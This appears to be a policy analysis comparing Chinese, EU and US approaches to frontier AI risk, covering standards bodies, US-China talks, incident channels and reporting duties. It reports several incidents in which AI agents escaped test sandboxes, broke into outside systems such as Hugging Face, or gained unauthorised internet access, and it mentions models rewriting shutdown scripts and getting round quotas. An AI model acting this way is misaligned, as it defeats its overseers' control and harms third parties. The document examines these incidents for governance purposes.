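A sensible compromise would be to let victims claim first from the deployer, because they can identify it and it chose the agent's permissions. The deployer could then recover its costs from the developer if the model had a dangerous tendency that the developer knew about, or would have found with competent testing, and did not disclose. Courts would need the power to order developers to hand over their test results, as the EU directive already allows for the claims it covers.

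Liability rules deter harm by making a company expect to pay for it, but no company can pay more than it owns or has insured. This limits even generous rules when the risks are most severe. An agent that deletes one archive might cost its developer a few thousand dollars, but one that disabled a country's hospitals could cause losses greater than the developer's entire value. Any damage beyond that would cost the developer nothing more.

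## Shared standards committees and talks between governments

Chinese and Western engineers have written AI standards together in committees since 2018. Their governments began official talks about AI risks in 2024. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they have published little about how either arrangement will work.

### How SC 42 makes a standard

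ISO and IEC, which publish the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, set up a joint subcommittee on AI, called SC 42, in 2017. It held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the Standardization Administration of China and the American National Standards Institute. An engineer from Huawei or Microsoft can take part only if a national body nominates them as an expert.

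Any member can propose a standard. The project goes ahead if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and at least five of them promise to supply experts. A working group then drafts the standard and revises it in response to members' comments. In the later votes, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

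Suppose 40 participating countries vote and nobody else does. A standard with 29 votes in favour and 11 against fails, despite 72.5% support, because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. To block a standard, China or the United States would therefore need ten other countries to vote against it too. Countries gain more influence by sending experts who write the early drafts.

The process usually takes two to three years, a long time in frontier AI. It also depends on broad agreement, so it suits subjects on which companies and governments already hold similar views.

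International standards are not binding. Each country decides whether to adopt a standard, and can either copy it exactly or publish a modified version that marks the technical differences.

### ISO/IEC 42001 in China

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. China adopted it without technical changes in November 2024 as GB/T 45081-2024. The prefix "GB/T" means the national standard is recommended, not mandatory.

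A company that wants a certificate has to put someone in charge of AI risks and assess both those risks and how its systems affect people and society. It then goes through an annex of 38 controls and justifies any it leaves out. Auditors check that the company follows its own procedures and corrects its mistakes.

A firm that sells customer-service agents in Hangzhou and Hamburg can therefore use one set of procedures in both cities, which saves money and gives Chinese and German auditors a common vocabulary. But certification does not guarantee protection against frontier risks. Anthropic was certified in January 2025, and its models still got into outside systems without authorisation in 2026. JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, is preparing a separate quality-management standard.

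SC 42's work that most closely addresses loss of control is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how people observe a system's state, how they take control from it, and what can go wrong during the handover. This is useful for cases like a delivery robot handing over to a remote operator. The specification has no tests for systems that try to avoid the handover, so it is less useful for a model that rewrites its shutdown script.

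The committee has also worked on guidance for human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105) and red teaming (ISO/IEC 42119-7). Both could apply to agents, although neither is specifically about them. A standard on red teaming could have the most effect on frontier models, because the EU, California and China all want developers to test for severe risks but none has an agreed method.

### Agent protocols at the Linux Foundation

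The most active shared work on agents takes place at the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In June 2025, Google gave it the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents exchange tasks. That December, the foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic contributed its Model Context Protocol.

Countries have no votes in the Linux Foundation. Companies pay for membership and seats on governing boards, while the engineers who maintain each project decide on technical changes, which anyone can propose in public. Huawei and Tencent have long been members. Chinese companies also use what the projects produce without waiting for China to adopt it as a national standard, and both Alibaba and Baidu added support for the Model Context Protocol in 2025. China's own Agent Interconnection Protocol may compete with these projects.

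American sanctions could have ended such cooperation. When the United States put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could legally discuss with Huawei's staff at standards meetings. The Commerce Department permitted standards work in 2020 and widened the exemption in 2022. US export controls mostly don't apply to published open-source code.

The subject matter also makes cooperation easier, because a shared message format makes both countries' products more useful and reveals nothing about how to build a better model. For the same reason, it does little to reduce frontier risks. An agent can use the protocol to request permission, but its model may still deceive the person who grants it.

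### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the meeting made no meaningful progress. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* attributes this to the diplomats and White House generalists in charge, who lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Carnegie Endowment notes that the American side did bring technical experts, so their presence was evidently not enough.

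Later in 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed. When Asia Society published its analysis, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart their governments' dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan the following week. China presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no statement of its own.

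On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counted that round as the first meeting of the two countries' AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

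Xi visited Washington a few days later. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold its next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The agreement doesn't require either country to test models, limit them or share results, and it sets no penalty for failing to report an incident.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is harmless as long as American officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. If a new federal definition covered only systems far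 more capable than humans, the two governments could disagree about whether a break-in by an ordinary AI agent should be raised through the safety channel.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement lists neither topic. A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a date for the November round.

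### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump called for cooperation in areas including super intelligence.

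In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes a more specific result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account doesn't mention it. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general approved an air campaign and then let software choose every target, that would satisfy the second version but not the first.

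Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi hadn't discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the summit, he also opposed global rules that could "control" or "stifle" AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The public record therefore shows little agreement beyond a shared principle of human control.

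### What an incident channel would have to do

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. Suppose a company in Shanghai is testing an agent, and the agent escapes the test environment and gets into the computers that run the cranes at the port of Seattle. The port's staff see an intrusion from Chinese IP addresses, and officials in Washington can't tell whether it is an accident, a crime or the start of a military attack.

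A message from Beijing within the hour could calm the situation. It would have to identify the company, the time of the escape and the addresses the agent used, and confirm that the company had cut off the agent's access. The port could check part of this. If traffic from the listed addresses stopped but the intrusion continued from others, the message would be incomplete or false.

However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who compares the plan with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and argues that without shared criteria, a government could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

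The threshold for reporting incidents to the other government is hard to set. If a government has to report only actual damage, the warning may arrive too late to prevent harm. Requiring a report every time an agent breaks out of a sandbox would produce so many messages that the other side would stop reading them carefully. A reasonable rule would be to report any escape that reaches a computer in the other country, whether or not it does damage there.

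Governments can also report only the accidents they know about. US federal law and China's AI rules don't require developers to report escapes during internal tests, and even the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold. Washington and Beijing could therefore first learn of an accident from the victim, even if they staffed the channel around the clock.

The OpenAI intrusion into an Australian health database shows how such an incident might arise. OpenAI says the intrusion happened in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia is an American ally and could ask for an explanation, but the same intrusion into a Chinese ministry would have been far harder to explain.

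### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

Three wider initiatives appeared in November 2026.

| Initiative | Commitments | Enforcement | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | None; no deadlines or common risk limits | Did not sign |
| Manchester Compact, which Britain proposed on 30 November | Would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | None yet; G20 declarations are not legally binding | Belongs to the G20 and supports human control in general terms |
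| UN framework, which the Secretary-General called for on 23 November | Countries would agree on how to manage AI risks within a year | Independent oversight, with its powers still to be settled | Wants the UN to be the main channel |

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already agreed to outside testing and incident reporting by signing the EU's much more detailed Code of Practice. The Call therefore adds most outside Europe, provided that its alerts reach governments that have no reporting law of their own. The Call's phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company decide that its newest model doesn't need an outside tester.

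China's absence doesn't necessarily mean it objects to the content. It joined the declaration on frontier risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and in February 2025 it signed a French-led statement on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. But it prefers bodies in which every country has a seat. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for the world, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that China supports the UN as the main channel.

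Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to negotiate the Manchester Compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can weaken the text. Both will probably accept the principle of human control, since Xi and Bessent each endorsed it in November. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because they would give outsiders access to companies that each government regards as strategic assets.

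Britain also has little domestic law to offer as an example. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter. This order makes it easier to adapt British rules to the compact, but other governments may ask why they should accept checks that Britain doesn't yet impose on its own developers.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has set the most ambitious timetable. Al Jazeera reports that he wants a framework backed by independent oversight by November 2027. By comparison, the international atomic energy agency that President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 took more than three years to begin work, in 1957. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, but neither can inspect laboratories or give orders to companies. A treaty could create such powers, but only over countries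 that ratify it.

China has shown more interest than the United States in common rules. People's Daily (2026), in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, reports Foreign Minister Wang Yi's proposal that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". China risks little by proposing this while Washington rejects global regulation. Beijing would show how serious it is by saying whether it would let international inspectors test Chinese models.

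### China's safety association and its counterparts

Officials who negotiate about frontier models need advice from technical experts. Britain has its AI Security Institute for this, and the United States has CAISI. Both test models themselves.

China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to scientists who began to worry about AI risks in the late 2010s. It launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, which is more accurate than "association" because it joins existing institutions and has no large organisation of its own. Canada, France and India built their institutes in a similar way.

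The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Tsinghua is the central member and supplies the association's address and telephone number. The best-known experts are the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

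When Singer and colleagues examined CnAISDA in 2025, its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It didn't test models, although several of its members did, and it couldn't require developers to do anything. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but the association's exact relationship with the government was unclear. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed the association largely to gain a place in global discussions, and they regard the concern of the association's experts about catastrophic risks as genuine.

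This arrangement makes CnAISDA a good conference host but a weak partner for an agreement. A British official can ask its experts how they would test a model for sandbagging, but the association can't promise that Alibaba or DeepSeek will run the test. China was also not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, so its experts were not part of the group when members began comparing their methods.

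CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could run a modest joint project without any new authority. They could download the same open-weight model, run the same test for deception and compare the scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, and any differences in the scores would show where their methods differ. The project would fit the view of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes quotes as favouring limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

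### Chips, mistrust and missing authority

Competition over chips affects talks between the two governments. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new US rule took effect that further restricts Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such restrictions. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count them among the threats to improving relations.

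The two governments see the controls in opposite ways. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. China's safety framework lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI supply chains. Chinese officials may therefore suspect that an American proposal to slow risky training is meant to keep China behind. American officials have a similar worry, since Trump has argued that slowing development at home would help China catch up.

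Both governments discuss hacking more than any other frontier risk, but it is also the subject on which they mistrust each other most. The United States accuses China of breaking into its critical infrastructure and of distilling American models. If an American team explained how it tests a model's hacking skills, it might teach China how to improve those skills. Asia Society considers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons a more promising first subject for talks, because neither government wants terrorists or other countries to gain knowledge of these weapons. The US Department of Energy could contribute experience, because its nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024.

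Verification is harder than in nuclear arms control, where inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph the silos. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and nobody can count the copies. The promise on military decisions is harder still to check, because an outside observer can't see whether an officer considered a target for ten minutes or clicked "approve" in a second. Large training runs are easier to detect, since they need big data centres and a lot of electricity. But observers can't tell what a model can do from a building's power use, and neither country is likely to let the other examine the servers.

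Even with more trust, it isn't clear who could carry out an agreement. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other US agency, but it can't regulate them. Its position within the government is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. Bessent leads the dialogue, but his Treasury Department has few staff to spare for AI.

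In China, the internet regulator, the planning agency, several ministries and the armed forces share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risks. If the two delegations agreed that every model with strong hacking capabilities must pass a test before release, the US government could only ask companies to take part, because Trump's June order rules out compulsory clearance. China's internet regulator could probably refuse to approve a chatbot for public use, but it would first need a suitable test and people who know how to run it.

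Asia Society expects the work to take at least one to two years and to begin with narrow measures on risks that both sides already recognise. It expects them to address loss of control and self-improving AI only in the most optimistic scenario.

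## Where the Chinese and Western texts agree and differ

Chinese and Western authorities name many of the same severe risks, but their rules require developers to respond differently. Two texts can use the same terms for a risk or principle without imposing the same duties. Even where the duties match, practice can still differ, since companies may neglect them and regulators may not check.

| Subject | China | EU and United States | Agreement |
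|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among many others | EU Code: the same three plus harmful manipulation; California: the same three | Wording |
| Trigger for duties | Binding: a public service that could influence opinion. Voluntary: setting, level of intelligence and scale of use | EU: 10^25 FLOP or designation; California: 10^26 FLOP; federal: no binding trigger | None |
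| Testing | Compulsory before public launch, mainly on content | EU: compulsory for systemic risks; California: companies follow their own published plans; federal: voluntary | Duty, in part: China and the EU both require tests, but of different things |
| Human control | Users have the final say over agents; AI stays under human control | EU: human oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027; Five Eyes: advice to approve high-stakes actions | Wording, and practice in some companies |
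| Incident reporting | General cybersecurity rules; the government has promised AI-specific measures | EU: 2 to 15 days; California: 15 days; New York: 72 hours from January 2027 | Wording |
| Outside assessment | Third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, with no binding duty for frontier risks | EU Code: outside testers, with exceptions; California: companies disclose whether they use them | Practice, in part |
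| Penalties for neglecting frontier risks | None specific to them | EU: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; California: $1 million per violation; federal: none | None |

Western governments have no single position. On penalties, the US federal government is closer to China than to the EU, because neither it nor China can fine a developer simply for neglecting a frontier risk. Even California's Attorney General relied on older law, the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

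### How far the list of severe risks is shared

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) gives an optimistic account of convergence. The opinion article, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes in July, identifies four concerns that recur in very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control.

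The article draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that wants a global agreement covering only these four risks. The agreement would apply to models that are trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and are also far more capable than earlier models. Developers would test them before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. GCSP compares this approach with civil aviation and nuclear safety, where countries began with narrow, practical measures and built larger institutions later.

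The texts agree most clearly on weapons and cyberattacks, which the EU's Code, California's SB 53 and TC260's frameworks all cover. Agreement on manipulation is much weaker. SB 53 leaves it out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and China's agent policy proposes using agents for "public opinion guidance". Chinese officials could order a campaign that a European regulator would investigate as harmful manipulation.

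The two governments can also agree that a risk exists but disagree about who poses it. Neither wants terrorists to build a biological weapon, but each also fears being hacked by the other. The Straits Times reports that in September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible serious risks to Chinese critical infrastructure.

The evidence for agreement on rules is weaker. GCSP counts statutes, drafts, voluntary frameworks and company policies together, so a Chinese recommendation can look equivalent to a European duty. The article reports that TC260 has a special tier for systems near 10^26 FLOP, but the grading principle in TC260's version 3.0 refers to setting, intelligence and scale of use, not compute. The proposed band starts at ten times the EU's threshold. The 72-hour deadline matches the one in New York's law, but not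 California's or any of the four deadlines in the EU's Code.

The proposal remains possible despite these mismatches, since governments could still negotiate a common threshold. But they would have to change their rules to adopt it, and the EU would have to accept a threshold that excludes many of the models it now regulates.

### Who has the final say over an agent

Chinese and Western texts are closer on human control of agents. China's policy reserves "ultimate decision-making authority" for the user, which Geopolitechs compares to European discussions of meaningful human control. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a person approve serious or hard-to-reverse actions. Singapore's guide gives similar advice and uses the approval steps in a coding agent from China's Tencent as a case study.

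The Chinese, EU and Five Eyes texts all keep a human in control of the agent, but they differ on who that is. If a recruiter uses an agent to sort job applications and send rejections, the recruiter decides under the Chinese policy, as the user. The EU's postponed rules on high-risk systems will require the employer to assign a competent person to oversee the agent, who may not be the recruiter. The Five Eyes agencies want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, so the recruiter couldn't turn off the approval step. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects might therefore have their case handled very differently under each arrangement.

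In China, "human control" also has a political meaning at the national level. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, writing about the 2025 edition of TC260's framework, called the move from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control a "major leap". According to China Daily, Wang listed national security and social stability as aims alongside humanity's long-term survival. Sheehan and Singer observe that, for the Communist Party, AI that escapes human control is also outside the party's control.

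An agent that publishes its user's banned political essay as instructed is under human control in the European sense, because the user can direct and stop it, but a Chinese official could regard it as a failure of control.

### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Companies' promises are stronger evidence of convergence, because Chinese drafters seem to have borrowed directly from an international text. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with Zhipu the only Chinese developer of frontier models among them. That December, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed, including Zhipu and DeepSeek.

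*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, compares the Chinese and Western companies' commitments. Both groups promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to give people inside the company responsibility for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. As an earlier parallel, Singer notes that China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration. A domestic version lets officials present an international idea as Chinese, which makes it easier to defend at home.

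The texts differ mainly on what happens after a bad test result. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines. A company identifies the capabilities that would be too dangerous and plans what it will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese commitments put more weight on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and include a promise about open-source safety. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was not overregulating.

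This is a large omission. Without a red line, a company that promises to test for severe threats hasn't promised to do anything about the results, even if it discovers that its model can help make a nerve agent.

In practice, Chinese and Western developers differed more than the texts suggest, at least at first. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers with the EU's Code. It lists safety frameworks for the five American ones (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, so its signature alone was poor evidence of what it would do. The comparison is a year old, and several Chinese developers have since released models more cautiously.

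American companies may not always keep their promises either. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog that had already accused OpenAI of a breach in February. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then released new models without them. If the group is right, California can seek a penalty, because SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework enforceable.

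China has no comparable way to enforce the December commitments, but they may matter more than a purely private pledge would, because the industry alliance that led the work operates under the industry ministry's guidance. According to Singer, recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The December commitments could also lead to binding rules, but two years later they have not led to any on frontier risks.

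### Backer's case that shared words hide different purposes

Backer's working paper, whose abstract Legal Theory Blog published in October 2026, is the main counterweight to the optimistic view. It centres on China's Implementation Opinions and finds competing ideas of what governance is for in the thirteen texts it compares:

- in the EU, protecting fundamental rights;
- in Singapore, market integrity;
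- for the Five Eyes, cybersecurity;
- in Canada, accountability within the bureaucracy;
- for the African Union, development and closing gaps in capability;
- in China, socialist modernisation under the coordination of party and state;
- in the United States, market sovereignty combined with national security.

Purposes matter most where a text is vague, because officials then have to decide what it means. For an agent that moderates online posts, "accountability" could mean that a user can challenge a deletion, or that the platform can prove to the authorities that it deleted everything they wanted removed. Two regulators enforcing the same wording could therefore push the same company in opposite directions.

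A regulator's purpose matters much less when a rule is technical. A developer that keeps a dangerous model in a closed test environment needs the same isolation whether the regulator wants to protect European rights or Chinese social stability. Much of the work on sandboxes, logs and agents' permissions is technical in this way, so Backer's argument is weaker for containment than for oversight.

The paper's choice of texts also limits what it can show about frontier models. The instruments listed in its abstract include the EU's AI Act and Trump's June order, but not SB 53, the EU's Code or TC260's framework. Those three have the most detailed language on deception and loss of control, so including them would probably show more agreement about risks.

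Backer's abstract notes that rhetoric tends to emphasise difference, while the texts themselves may differ less than it suggests. It adds that none of the instruments adequately addresses what happens when agents start to perform the work of government instead of assisting with it. This is already a practical question in China, whose agent policy proposes agents that manage public tenders from start to finish.

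### The two meanings of "systemic risk"

In EU law, a systemic risk must stem from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Chinese texts use "systemic risk" for harm that spreads through a connected system, however capable the AI is. The agent policy calls for preventing systemic risks but doesn't define them. TC260 is more specific in its discussion of robots. If one machine fails, or the protocol that coordinates the group has a flaw, the fault can spread from machine to machine until the whole system stops or causes a chain of accidents.

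Suppose 300 warehouse robots share their positions to avoid collisions. If one starts sending false positions and the others crash or block the aisles, TC260 would call this a systemic risk. Under EU law it almost certainly isn't one, because the robots can run on small models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

If a frontier model gives one terrorist detailed help with a pathogen, the EU's Code treats this as a systemic risk even if no other computer is involved. TC260's classification puts it under weapons misuse instead, because no fault spreads from one connected system to another.

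OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a further meaning of "systemic" by using the word for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, which avoids repetition. But only California's category depends on the number of casualties or the dollar amount of damage.

The two meanings of "systemic risk" overlap where thousands of companies use agents based on the same frontier model. A flaw in that model could cause failures across connected systems, and EU law covers the model itself. Outside this overlap, if both sides promised to "prevent systemic risks", Chinese officials could inspect coordination protocols while European officials evaluated frontier models, and both could report that they had kept the promise.

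### What each government makes compulsory

Chinese and EU rules differ most in what developers must check their models for. A Chinese company must test a public chatbot's answers to political questions before launch, while tests for sandbagging or hacking remain largely voluntary. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess severe risks, but not whether a model's answers support the government.

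A company can meet both sets of rules, but the work for each takes staff and time from the other. A safety team with ten people and a month before launch will do the compulsory work first. In Hangzhou, that may mean testing the model with thousands of questions about history and national unity, while a developer in Paris above the EU's threshold would need to spend more of the month testing whether its model can break into a network.

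If Beijing extended its existing pre-launch checks to cover severe risks, its binding rules on frontier models could go from some of the weakest to some of the strictest.

Outside assessment is mostly voluntary in both countries, but practice has gone further than the law. The British AI Security Institute has tested a model from China's Moonshot, and Concordia AI's monitoring platform in Beijing evaluates both Chinese and Western models. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and include a role for outside bodies and security researchers in auditing open models. China hasn't proposed independent monitors who work inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports.

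### Open models

Chinese policy treats open models mainly as an asset that needs safer handling. The agent policy promotes open-source frameworks, and the December 2024 commitments call for appropriate safety measures when companies release models openly. EU law exempts open models from some paperwork but keeps the systemic-risk duties, on the reasoning that open release doesn't make a dangerous capability safer.

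The Hugging Face attack supports both positions. According to The Straits Times, the company analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the investigation. Investigators needed a model that would examine attack code without refusing, but attackers also want a model that won't refuse, and they can download the same one.

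Open releases in China also affect duties in Europe, because the EU's Code doesn't require companies to secure models weaker than those anyone can download. If a Chinese laboratory openly releases a model stronger than a European company's, the European company can relax its security and still comply. This is logical for each company, since thieves would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it means that the most permissive major developer partly determines how well everyone else must protect their models.

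### How likely loss of control is

Many of the Chinese experts whose views Geopolitechs describes think quotas, permissions and a shutdown switch are enough to keep agents under human control.

Part of the reply comes from China itself, since the cases TC260 cites in version 3.0 include models that got around limits of this kind.

The Hugging Face case shows how each limit can fail. The California Attorney General says OpenAI's agents were misusing other organisations' resources in the weeks before the attack, and a quota on OpenAI's own computers does not limit the computing power an agent takes elsewhere. Permissions didn't keep the agents out of Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it days later, from the victim, so it could not have known to use a shutdown button before then.

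Yet the complaint also contains the best argument for the sceptics. California's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. They call the attack entirely foreseeable because, they say, OpenAI removed safeguards for its experiments and tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this account, stronger containment and log monitoring would have prevented the attack. The Chinese experts take a similar view.

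The main question is whether such defences, which are mostly software, will keep up as models get better at finding flaws. The sceptics are right about a purchasing agent with a small budget, but they are much less convincing about a frontier model with strong hacking skills and network access.

The problem extends beyond American laboratories. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at the British AI Security Institute. Chinese officials had begun to take loss of control seriously well before that. The 2025 edition of TC260's framework described how AI might suddenly become much more intelligent and then try to gain power, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the new principle on loss of control to threats to human survival.

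The disagreement about likelihood exists within both countries, so a Chinese sceptic may agree more with the White House than with TC260. In September, Trump told reporters that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes", in the same week that he agreed with Xi to share information on AI dangers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown.

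### Who would have to report an escape

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The event is a good test for the comparison because Chinese and Western authorities both say they worry about this kind of behaviour. The table shows what each text would require in response to the internet access alone, without assuming any further harm. The Chinese rows show what would be required if the same thing had happened at a Chinese developer.

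| Text | Report to | Deadline | Does internet access alone require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not |
| California, SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, and not in force until January 2027 |
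| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Minister of Science and ICT | None fixed | Probably not, while officials consider that no model meets the test |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody | None | No |
| China, Interim Measures | Nobody, for a model without public users | None | No |
| China, TC260's framework | Nobody, as a duty | None | No, because it is voluntary |

The EU comes closest to requiring a report, but internet access alone probably doesn't count as the serious cybersecurity breach that triggers the five-day deadline. As with the German wiki, OpenAI might have to update its report on a related model already on the market because of the escape, but that update has no fixed deadline. OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act doesn't cover research models.

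California's law doesn't cover the event alone, for the same reasons it didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The event involves no injury, and getting past a restriction isn't necessarily deception. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the narrower scope that excluded the July attack a mistake.

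The state might still learn of the escape from the confidential summaries large developers send it about the risks of using models internally. But a model in training may not count as being used internally. OpenAI's framework applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from models getting round oversight mechanisms.

China's TC260 describes this behaviour more directly than any of the Western laws do. Yet a Chinese developer whose model escaped in this way would have no AI-specific duty to tell anyone. The incident-reporting measures that the planning agency promised in November could create such a duty if they cover models without public users.

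The new channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't help if neither government heard about the escape. A law that combined TC260's description of the behaviour with New York's deadline would have required a report within three days, but no government has such a law.

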